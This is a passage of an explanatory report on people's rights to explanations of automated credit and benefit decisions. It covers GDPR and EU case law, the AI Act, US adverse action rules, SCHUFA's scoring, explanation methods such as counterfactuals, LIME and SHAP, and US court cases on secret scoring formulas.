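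If the bureau replies that it considers payment history and address, that is true of every applicant and gives her nothing to dispute. The formula would help her here, but only because it is short. She could do little with a formula of a few hundred terms. The useful answer is that she would have reached 620 without the bill, or with the bill if she had lived at her address for 14 years. If the bill belongs to somebody else, she now knows that correcting the record would have got her the contract.

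The Court said only that the Vienna judges "could" find such an answer sufficient, so companies may explain themselves in other ways. The Swiss legal site CDBF considers this kind of answer a good method in its commentary on the judgment, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press office wrote that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used "and how", while the corresponding paragraph in the English text of the judgment mentions only which data. The difference is probably small, since a company can hardly explain a procedure without explaining how it used the data.

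### Trade secrets and the power to check

CK got less from the Court than the expert had proposed. Article 15 separately gives her access to the data the bureau holds about her, so she can check whether it is correct. If the bureau prepared a different profile for the phone operator, she can also obtain that profile and an explanation of why it differs from the score she received. But the Court did not hold that she must get the formula or the list of other people's scores, so she may understand the bureau's explanation and still be unable to check independently whether it is true.

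A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data can no longer decide for itself whether to withhold it. It must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance like this, because the authority or court must weigh each case separately.

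This helps anyone willing to file a complaint or a lawsuit, but others may notice little difference. The academic blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) concedes this. It describes disclosure to an authority as a first step, but points out that consumers still cannot require the bureau to tell them directly how much weight it gives each piece of data. Few people will go to an authority over a €10 phone contract, and fewer will persist as long as CK did.

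Some authorities and courts have taken a strict view since then. Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade association for financial service providers in a letter that a blanket description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that each answer had to address the person's own case. It said it would apply the judgment immediately and could fine companies that failed to provide the information or to cooperate.

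The German regional court LG Bayreuth (2025) went further on April 29, when it ordered a credit bureau to give a woman information about her score. According to the published headnotes, the bureau must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and it cannot withhold this to protect its trade secrets. The EU judgment does not expressly require weights, and it leaves room for an authority or court to protect some secrets. The Bayreuth decision does not bind other German courts, which may disagree with it.

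### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before the judgment, legal scholars had argued for most of a decade about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the binding articles give people only general information about how a system works. One of their arguments was that Article 15's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what a company must tell people when it obtains their data. Usually no decision has been made at that point, so the phrase could hardly mean an explanation of a decision in Article 15.

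Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. They read Article 15 as giving a right to explanation, whether or not it uses the word. The two sides disagreed mainly about method, since one relied on the text's wording and drafting and the other on its purpose.

The CJEU agreed with those who interpret Article 15 according to its purpose. It held that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result, and it used recital 71 to interpret the binding article.

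In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) still called the right's existence contested. They wrote that Articles 13 to 15 mainly entitle people to information, without "a substantive right to a detailed explanation". That is now hard to maintain for solely automated decisions with serious effects, though they may still be right that the explanation need not be detailed. The Court wanted explanations to be concise and didn't say how specific they have to be about any one factor.

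The law is also unsettled for decisions in which a human took a real part. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so companies can argue that they don't owe this information in other cases. The Datenschutzbehörde wrote only that the ruling applies "at any rate" to decisions covered by Article 22. If a loan officer weighs a score against other evidence and refuses an applicant, she may have no right under Article 15 to an explanation from the bank, although the bureau may owe her one if the bank drew strongly on the score.

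### What an Article 86 explanation would contain

The AI Act fills part of this gap, at least in principle. Article 86 requires the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right to this explanation also covers decisions that a human made, but people probably cannot use it before December 2027.

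A bank could perhaps comply with Article 86 by telling an applicant that its model had recommended refusal, that a loan officer had agreed after looking at her bank statements, and that the main reasons were her existing debts and a recent change of job. This would give her some idea of what the officer did, which the GDPR explanation need not cover. But Article 86 does not expressly require the bank to explain how the model used her data. A bank that bought the model may not know much about this and can pass on only what the supplier has told it.

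The part about the system's role could be the more useful one. If the bank admits that the officer always follows the model, the applicant has evidence that the decision was solely automated and can claim the fuller explanation under the GDPR. The bank's lawyers will presumably anticipate this and word the reply carefully. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could also guide courts when they interpret Article 86, but the two provisions are worded differently, so it is uncertain how much of the judgment would apply.

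### Refusal notices in American credit law

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The lender can either state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The same rules apply whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

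The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out the explanation that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which is close to what Metropolitan told Louis. The rule did not help her because the Act covers credit and she was applying for an apartment.

These notices are meant to be brief. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if it doesn't tell her that four years was too short. In the phone example, an American lender might list "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of residence". The applicant would learn that her file showed an unpaid bill and could dispute it, but she would not learn that the bill alone had led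 to the refusal. If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, federal credit-reporting law also entitles her to the score and the main factors that lowered it.

A lender that uses a machine-learning model may be unable to work out its own principal reasons for refusing an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer credit, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and that they cannot defend themselves by arguing that their model is too opaque. In Circular 2023-03, the Bureau addressed the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons next to boxes. It warned lenders not to tick the nearest box if it did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

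The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. This does not necessarily mean that the Bureau now thinks its reading of the law was wrong. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the policy, the Bureau would withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

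The Act and the relevant requirement in Regulation B do not depend on the circulars. The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a refused borrower can still argue that a vague notice is unlawful. But she can no longer cite the regulator's current position in support, and lenders have less reason to expect the Bureau to pursue them.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | US adverse action notice |
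|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company that makes the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The organisation that used the system | The lender |
| Role of automation | Solely automated decision | Decision based on the output of a high-risk system | Irrelevant |
| Does the person have to ask? | Yes, for an explanation of her own result | Yes | Not for the notice, but sometimes for the reasons |
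| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Specific principal reasons |
| What it may leave out | The full formula, and details that an authority or court agrees to protect | How the system used the person's data | How or why each factor counted against the applicant |

Of the three, the American notice is the least informative about how a model works, but it is probably the easiest to get. The lender has to send it without waiting for a complaint, so CK would have had something to dispute within weeks.

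### What insurers told customers who asked

In a study published in 2022, Jacob Dexe and colleagues examined what explanations people actually receive by recruiting insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The researchers found shortcomings and omissions in the replies.

The language versions of the GDPR differ, which could lead companies to interpret the same duty differently. The CJEU noted that the Dutch text asks for "useful" information and the Romanian for "relevant" information, while the Spanish and Polish put more weight on the information's importance. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so a company can't rely on whichever is the least demanding.

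The insurers answered before the judgment, and the customers were asking about a price, not a refusal. The study is therefore better evidence of companies' uncertainty about what they owed than of what a refused borrower would receive today.

### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, the German bureau that withheld its inputs and weights from OQ as trade secrets, now publishes much more. It introduced a new score on March 17, 2026. Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that people can see the criteria and even calculate the result themselves. The score has twelve criteria, each worth a certain number of points, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026), whereas the legal scholar Blasek (2025) had put the number of SCHUFA's criteria at more than 250. SCHUFA says that age, origin, gender and name are not among the twelve.

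In one respect, SCHUFA has done more than the Court of Justice required. It has in effect published its formula, and made it simple enough to serve as a reasonable explanation.

But the company that refused someone may not have used this score. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, an undated page on its website, that about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. A person can therefore calculate a good score at home and be refused because of a different one. Something similar seems to have happened to CK. Before disputing any of the twelve criteria, the person should ask the company which score it received. If it was an older one, the published points will not explain the refusal, and the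 person has to ask SCHUFA for an explanation under Article 15.

Publishing a score also helps only those who look at it. In *SCHUFA-Score*, Fiedler (2026) reported on a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood the logic behind it.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), is based on complaints that local advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The centres select particularly striking cases, so the complaints cannot show how often SCHUFA gives poor answers, as the federation points out. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, so even a very small share of them could produce many complaints.

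Many complained that their rating had dropped overnight although nothing in their finances had changed. One had more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts, and felt harmed by a score of 695. Some asked SCHUFA what had caused the change and got only general remarks about the method. This may be because explaining a drop requires the details of the old score, while the published points supposedly let people work out only the new one. SCHUFA says that the two scores are not directly comparable, so some of these drops may reflect a new scale more than a worse assessment of the person's creditworthiness.

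Other complaints concerned the data. One man who wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address was told to provide and pay for an official certificate of residence. SCHUFA did not tell him where the wrong information had come from. Another wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had heard nothing when he contacted an advice centre about a month later. The GDPR normally gives companies one month to respond, so SCHUFA may have been only slightly late, if at all.

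The published criteria also gave people new grounds for objection. Many thought it unfair that moving house, switching to a cheaper bank or having no old credit card could lower their scores. One asked what his apartment had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the normal circumstances of someone his age as risk factors. Age is not one of the criteria, but someone his age is too young to have had a credit card for 15 years. These people understood the reasons well enough but objected to the rules, and a better explanation of their own scores would not have changed those rules.

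German law on scoring is also changing. A new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act applies from November 2026, and vzbv expects it to set more precise requirements for transparency and for the data bureaus may use. People still have to enforce their individual rights through the GDPR. The text in a Bundestag paper exempts certain kinds of scoring from the ban on solely automated decisions, so German law also has to provide the safeguards for challenging those scores. The right to an explanation should still apply, because Article 15 covers automated decisions whichever exception makes them lawful.

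For now, an explanation does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider the result. One man in the federation's sample disagreed with his score and asked SCHUFA to review it. By his account, SCHUFA replied only that the score was correct and that the company could not change it.

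## What explanation methods can prove about a decision

SCHUFA told the man in the consumer federation's sample that his score was correct. To challenge that reply successfully, he would have needed evidence that the score was wrong. Companies can generate reasons for a score in several ways, and each gives the person different information to use in a challenge. The differences are easiest to see on a scorecard small enough to check by hand.

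### A refusal by 40 points

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and approves everyone with at least 450 points. One applicant gets 410.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 180 | 220 | 40 |
| Debt | 140 | 230 | 90 |
| Credit history | 90 | 160 | 70 |
| Total | 410 | 610 | 200 |

American credit law requires the lender to name its principal reasons. Ranking the factors by points lost gives debt, then credit history, then income. But almost everyone loses points against a perfect score, so this ranking may not show what set her apart from the people the lender approved. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote two other methods from the official commentary on Regulation B. The lender can compare her with the average applicant, or with the average of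 those who only just passed. With some invented averages, the main reason changes:

| Compared with (income, debt, history) | Income | Debt | Credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect score (220, 230, 160) | −40 | −90 | −70 | Debt |
| All applicants (185, 190, 120) | −5 | −50 | −30 | Debt |
| Applicants who just passed (165, 160, 130) | +15 | −20 | −40 | Credit history |

All three rankings are accurate, though in the last one her income counts in her favour. She cannot learn from any of them what would have got her the loan.

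A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the input for the decision to change. Suppose a lender's scorecard starts at 230 points for debt and takes off 10 for every €1,000 owed, and gives 10 points for each year without a missed payment. The lender's records show an applicant with €9,000 of debt and nine years without a missed payment. She fell 40 points short, so she would have passed with €5,000 of debt, with 13 clean years, or with €7,000 of debt and 11 clean years. A higher income would have been enough only if it had earned the full 220 points available for income.

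Suppose the lender's record is wrong. She owes €3,000, and the other €6,000 on the record is a loan she has already repaid. Correcting the record adds 60 points, which brings her to 470 and reverses the refusal. A smaller mistake might not have changed the decision. If the record had been €3,000 too high, the correction would have added 30 points and left her at 440.

Whether she discovers the mistake depends on which counterfactual the lender picks. If it mentions the €5,000, she knows something is wrong because she already owes less than that, but if it mentions the 13 years, she learns nothing about the debt. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for a mortgage applicant. They conclude that the bank would do much better to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is right.

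### Finding reasons in a model that has no points

A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one can depend on the others, so there is no fixed table of points showing what each input contributed. Explanation methods instead run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and record how the output changes.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out how to do this for counterfactuals. The program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired result y′. It minimises

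λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The left-hand term is large while the altered applicant still gets the wrong result, and d measures how far she is from the real one. The program raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to the target. It also starts the search from several random points, which can turn up several different answers.

To compute d, somebody has to decide how many euros of debt equal a year of credit history. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies in the data (the median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. Suppose debts in the scorecard example typically vary by €4,000 and clean histories by two years. Cutting the debt by €4,000 then counts as a distance of 1 and adding four years of history as 2, so the program reports the debt change. If another lender used the same scorecard for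 the same applicant, but its customers' debts typically varied by €2,000 and their histories by five years, the distances would be 2 and 0.8, and the program would report the history change.

The choice of distance measure can also produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and searched for the changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With a plain distance measure, one student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed an impossible −1.6. With the measure they recommend, his grades stayed the same and only his exam score changed.

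LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) instead generates many invented applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. On the scorecard, LIME would find −10 points per €1,000 of debt and +10 per clean year, because the card is already a weighted sum. For a more complicated model, the weights describe only the model's behavior for applicants similar to the real one, and whoever runs the program decides how similar.

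SHAP divides the output among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It starts with a comparison applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, and calculates how much each swap changes the score. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order of swapping. In the scorecard example, the average applicant scores 495 points. SHAP assigns −5 points to income, −50 to debt and −30 to history, which brings the total down to the real applicant's 410.

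The order makes no difference in that model, but it does in others. Suppose the lender deducts another 30 points from anyone who has both more than €8,000 of debt and fewer than ten clean years. The applicant's score is now 380. If the program swaps in her debt first, debt lowers her score by 50 points and history lowers it by 60. If it swaps in her history first, history lowers her score by 30 points and debt lowers it by 80. SHAP reports the averages, −65 for debt and −45 for history. In practice, the program usually compares her with many applicants instead of one.

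LIME and SHAP can therefore differ without either being wrong. For someone with exactly average debt, SHAP attributes nothing to debt on the original card, while LIME still reports −10 points per €1,000.

### Conflicting and convenient reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Most compared the top inputs, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, rather than the numbers themselves, because a LIME weight and a SHAP value measure different things.

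In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers described settling disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them. These are small samples from several years ago, and they don't show how often a refused borrower would get conflicting reasons. But Krishna and colleagues also tested six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed.

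If several accurate explanations are available, a company can pick the one that suits it. A lender that doesn't want to discuss its debt records could run SHAP against applicants who just passed, which makes credit history the main reason. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender also chooses which outcome to explain. It might tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan but not how to get a cheaper one. They also worry that counterfactuals built around the features that are easiest to change could hide that a decision depended largely on something like race.

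The company can also design the model to mislead the explanation program. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this. Both rely on invented applicants, who often look slightly unrealistic. A model could detect them and apply a harmless rule to them but a different rule to real people.

The bioethicist Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, argues that methods such as these only approximate a complex model and are too unreliable a basis for overturning unfair decisions. He would allow full automation only with models that people can read directly. The objection applies well to LIME but less well to counterfactuals, because anyone who can rerun the model can check whether the changed input produces the other decision.

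Being able to follow a model's reasoning also doesn't establish whether its decision was right. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a very small decision tree on a public dataset of 1,000 German loans. The tree refused one applicant because of the state of his current account and because he wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. That reasoning is easy to follow, but the dataset records him as a good risk.

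### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the person's true outcome, the decision the facts warrant, and the decision the lender actually made.

| | Question | The applicant with the wrong debt record |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Would she repay? | Nobody can know yet |
| Warranted decision | Given correct data and an accurate estimate of her chance of repaying, would she pass the lender's cut-off? | Yes, with 470 points, if the scorecard is accurate |
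| Actual decision | What did the lender's model make of the data it held? | Refusal, with 410 points |

A decision can be based on accurate data and still be wrong about the person. Suppose a lender requires a score of 450, which corresponds to a 90% chance of repaying. Of 100 applicants with accurate scores of 440, 88 would repay, but the lender refuses all 100. Each refusal is justified by the lender's own standard. The lender's data and arithmetic contain no mistakes, so none of the 88 can overturn their refusal by finding one.

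The paper calls a decision "normatively contestable" if it conflicts with the true outcome and "epistemically contestable" if it conflicts with what the facts warrant. A borrower can realistically hope to prove that a decision conflicts with what the facts warrant. To show that it conflicts with the true outcome, she needs facts the lender never considered, and even those only improve the estimate of whether she will repay.

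### An error somewhere nearby

Many researchers have hoped explanations would expose mistakes by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues looked for such a clash in the German loan data and found an applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 but whom the model would have approved if he had asked for 38 more. LIME gave a similar result, with a positive weight on the amount requested.

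If two almost identical requests deserve the same answer, the model must have got one of them wrong. But the mistake may have been approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct.

To show that this can happen, Freiesleben and colleagues construct a model that doubles low probabilities. Suppose it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. It correctly refuses a person whose real chance is 20%, estimating it at 40%, but wrongly approves a very similar person whose real chance is 26%, estimating it at 52%. The refused person could point to the other's approval but would still have no grounds for overturning the refusal.

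A LIME weight in the wrong direction proves even less. In the same invented model, above a certain point, the estimate falls as the real chance rises. Someone with a 60% chance gets an estimate of 80%, and someone with a 70% chance gets 60%. The estimates move in the wrong direction, but both people pass the 50% threshold, as they should. The paper reaches a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions sufficient to fix the model's decision. It concludes that such explanations show, at most, that there is an error somewhere near the person's case.

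Even that depends on common sense being right. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high incomes sometimes go with unstable self-employment.

The logic holds, but the German example also shows why a strange explanation is worth following up. Freiesleben and colleagues picked the closest flip among all the refused applicants, using a decision tree grown without limit. That tree was right 68% of the time. Since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks, the lender would have been right slightly more often by approving everybody. The applicant could not have proved from the 38 that his refusal was wrong, but he would have had good reason to ask how accurate the model was.

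### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision under the decision-maker's own standards: incorrect data, predictive multiplicity and neglected overruling evidence.

The scorecard applicant has the first kind. She has to prove that she owes €3,000 and show that the corrected figure changes the result. Her argument assumes that the scorecard gives the right result when the data are correct. A lender could deny this only by admitting that it can't rely on its own model.

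Suppose instead that the record is right and she does owe €9,000. She may still be able to show that the decision depended on chance. Developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random seed used in training, so equally good models can disagree about the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity. For example, if the lender trains ten equally good models, three might approve her and seven refuse.

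If her facts warrant approval, the seven models that refuse her are wrong, so a model picked at random has a 70% chance of being wrong about her. If they warrant refusal, the three that approve her are wrong, and the chance is 30%. The chance is therefore at least 30%, even if nobody knows which decision is correct. In general, the lower bound is the smaller of the two shares.

This estimate rests on several assumptions:

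- Her facts warrant one of the two decisions, and the models had correct data about her.
- All ten models come from the same development process and perform about equally well.
- Whoever drew the ten did so at random and without looking at her case. Someone who kept training models until a few approved her would prove nothing.
- The lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, which is in effect another random pick.

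Ten models are also too few for a precise figure. If three of ten approve her, the share that would approve her among all the models the lender could have trained could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If 30 of 100 approve her, the range narrows to 21–40%.

The 30% is a lower bound on the chance that a randomly chosen model errs, before its decision is known. It is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If her facts warrant refusal, the seven models that refused her are correct and the 30% comes entirely from the three that approved. The bound can also be zero when a refusal is mistaken. If all ten models had used the wrong debt record, for example, they might all have refused her.

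For that reason, predictive multiplicity seems a better argument for reviewing her case than for approving the loan. It shows that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice, so the lender can hardly claim to be sure of it. But the lender could reply that seven out of ten models agreed with the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to tell each person how much equally good models disagree about her, though they concede that training and checking all those models could be a considerable burden.

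Neglected overruling evidence is any fact that would change the decision but that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Mary Louis's references from her landlords were evidence of this kind. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes with additional facts than without them. This supports letting people submit such evidence, but it doesn't show how much weight a particular document deserves. The scorecard applicant is 40 points short but may have paid her rent on time for ten years. The card has no row for rent, so a person has to judge whether her record makes up the difference, and she and the lender will probably negotiate.

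### Getting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote, whose paper appeared a few months later, require less. They distinguish a triggering standard, which is met when the evidence is strong enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, which is met when it is strong enough to change the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person can meet only the triggering standard, by showing a serious possibility of error.

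Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from this difference. Freiesleben and colleagues mean that explanations are insufficient to reverse a decision, and they accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge. Huang and Grote never claim that an ordinary counterfactual proves a decision wrong.

One of their examples is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated him differently if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. In Huang and Grote's account, the counterfactual helps him argue that the model is wrong about him. In the other paper's terms, his diagnosis is overruling evidence. Both descriptions fit the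 case because the counterfactual shows him which fact to bring, and the diagnosis gives the hospital a reason to change the rating.

The papers differ more over discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the employer's measure, but they argue that Kenji can rely on the counterfactual about race, which may be enough on its own to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues don't dispute this, because they leave such ethical objections aside.

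In Wachter and colleagues' law school experiment, the search for counterfactuals reached an average prediction for both Black students among the five by changing their race to white. This is evidence that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But a company can't show that race was irrelevant by producing a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged, because another counterfactual might change it.

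| Evidence | Enough for a review? (Huang and Grote) | Enough to reverse the decision? (Freiesleben and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 38 more would have brought approval | Perhaps, if it suggests a serious possibility of error | No |
| Being white would have brought approval | Yes, and possibly enough to reverse the decision | Outside their framework |
| The correct debt brings the score to 470 | Yes | Yes, if the scorecard is otherwise right |
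| Three of ten equally good models approve | Probably, since they count uncertainty as useful information | It can be, as a sign that the decision may not fit the facts |
| A relevant fact that the model left out | Yes, if it makes an error likely enough | Yes, if the fact would change a sound estimate |

How seriously to take an oddity like the 38 remains in dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues call it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. If any strange result were enough for a review, almost every refused applicant could eventually qualify. Huang and Grote leave the threshold to the law and practice of each field, and they require even a suspicious counterfactual about an inadmissible trait to be robust, so they might not grant a review over the 38 either.

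The standard of evidence for triggering a review matters most to people who have no right to one. Where Article 22 of the GDPR gives someone the right to contest a decision, its text does not require them to present evidence first, though they still need evidence to win.

### What-if access

Both papers propose letting people test the model themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access, where the person enters alternative values and gets back the model's prediction. The scorecard applicant would enter €3,000 of debt and see 470 points. She would no longer need the lender to choose a counterfactual that exposes the mistake, but she would still have to prove what she owes.

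A test like this changes one value and leaves everything else as it was. This simplification does little harm when the aim is to find errors, because a clerk who types in the wrong debt does not usually change the applicant's income as well. Researchers usually see holding the other values fixed as a weakness. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who changes jobs to increase his income but loses his length of employment, so he may still not get the loan.

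Lenders have a reason to restrict the number of tests, since the results can reveal how the model works. If the scorecard applicant enters €8,000 and gets 420 points, she knows that each €1,000 lowers her score by 10 points. A few more queries would reveal most of the card. Even if the lender returned only "approved" or "refused", about four tries in steps of €1,000 would find the €5,000 limit. For more complex models, Huang and Grote warn that repeated queries can let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, so they accept a limit on queries.

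Testing one trait at a time can miss discrimination. A woman who is not white might have received the same decision if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but a different one if she had been a white man. To rule out discrimination, she therefore has to test combinations of traits. Ten traits with two possible values each give 1,023 combinations besides her own.

Most people would also not know which queries to use. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the law, the subject and the model could help them choose. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. He may not have realised that his condition had anything to do with the result. A case worker who knew his medical history and his good reports from earlier jobs could have suggested testing whether a different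 personality score would have changed the result. Such help costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much of it a decision-maker should have to provide.

The tests also have to run on the model that made the decision. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and a newer version might approve the applicant for reasons unrelated to any error in the old one. She could then show that she would get the loan today, but not that the lender was wrong to refuse her.

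## Obtaining records and code, and filing the challenge

The scorecard applicant could overturn her refusal by proving that she owed €3,000, not €9,000, but only because she knew which entry was wrong. Most people don't know what went wrong, and the decision-maker or its software supplier holds the records they could use to find out. What is worth requesting depends on the mistake they suspect.

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
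|---|---|---|
| Stored data about the person | A wrong or outdated entry | Whether the entry affected the result |
| Output and threshold | How close the decision was | Whether the output was right |
| Logs | Which version of the system ran, on what data, and what an employee did afterwards | Whether the employee thought about the case |
| Comparable cases | Different results for similar people | Which of the results was wrong |
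| Documentation and test results | How the system should work and how often it failed in tests | Whether the program follows the documentation |
| Source code | A rule that conflicts with the law | Errors in the data, and much of what a machine-learning model does |
| A rerun with other inputs | Whether a correction or a personal trait changes the result | Whether the new result is right |

Source code is not always the most useful item to obtain, though it gets the most attention. If a program applies a statute's conditions, a programmer can compare the code with the statute line by line. With a machine-learning model, the code mostly describes how to combine numbers that are stored in a separate file. Someone who suspects a typing error needs neither the code nor that file.

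### Secret teacher scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. The district classed teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

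Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal a right to a hearing, where they could bring a representative and cross-examine witnesses. But Judge Stephen Smith found in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas that they had no meaningful way to check their scores. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not verify the scores it received. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The plaintiffs' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

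The district had also told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. Smith concluded that a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify her own. He relied on a 1982 case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested.

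The district argued that teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but he did not think this allowed the district to violate its employees' rights. He reasoned that if an agency cannot dismiss people fairly using a secret formula, it must give up the policy, and the company can keep its formula.

In May 2017 the judge allowed this claim to proceed but rejected the others, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure, because in his view the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The teachers never obtained the formula, but they won a settlement that October. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

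### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor fills in forms about needs such as feeding and toileting, and the state's software turns the answers into an annual budget. For one woman in 2011, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the total for the other items.

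Participants whose budgets had fallen sued the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The notices did not explain the cuts, and the plaintiffs complained that the state would not disclose its "secret" algorithm, as Courthouse News reported. During the lawsuit, the plaintiffs learned how the state had built the algorithm. According to the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, the state had started with 3,512 records, but so many were faulty or incomplete that the software could use only 733. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The state knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little.

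Its own staff estimated that the formula produced inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants. Yet when participants could still ask an employee to reconsider, 62% of the reviewed budgets went up. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because people whose budgets were clearly too low had more reason to ask.

Errors could also come from the assessor's questionnaire, where a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the completed booklet, but they could not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, because its publisher feared heavy losses if copies circulated. Judge Lynn Winmill weighed the publisher's concern against the risk of wrong budgets, as *Mathews v. Eldridge* requires, and sided with the participants. He noted that a court order could keep the booklet confidential and that participants would usually need only the scoring pages.

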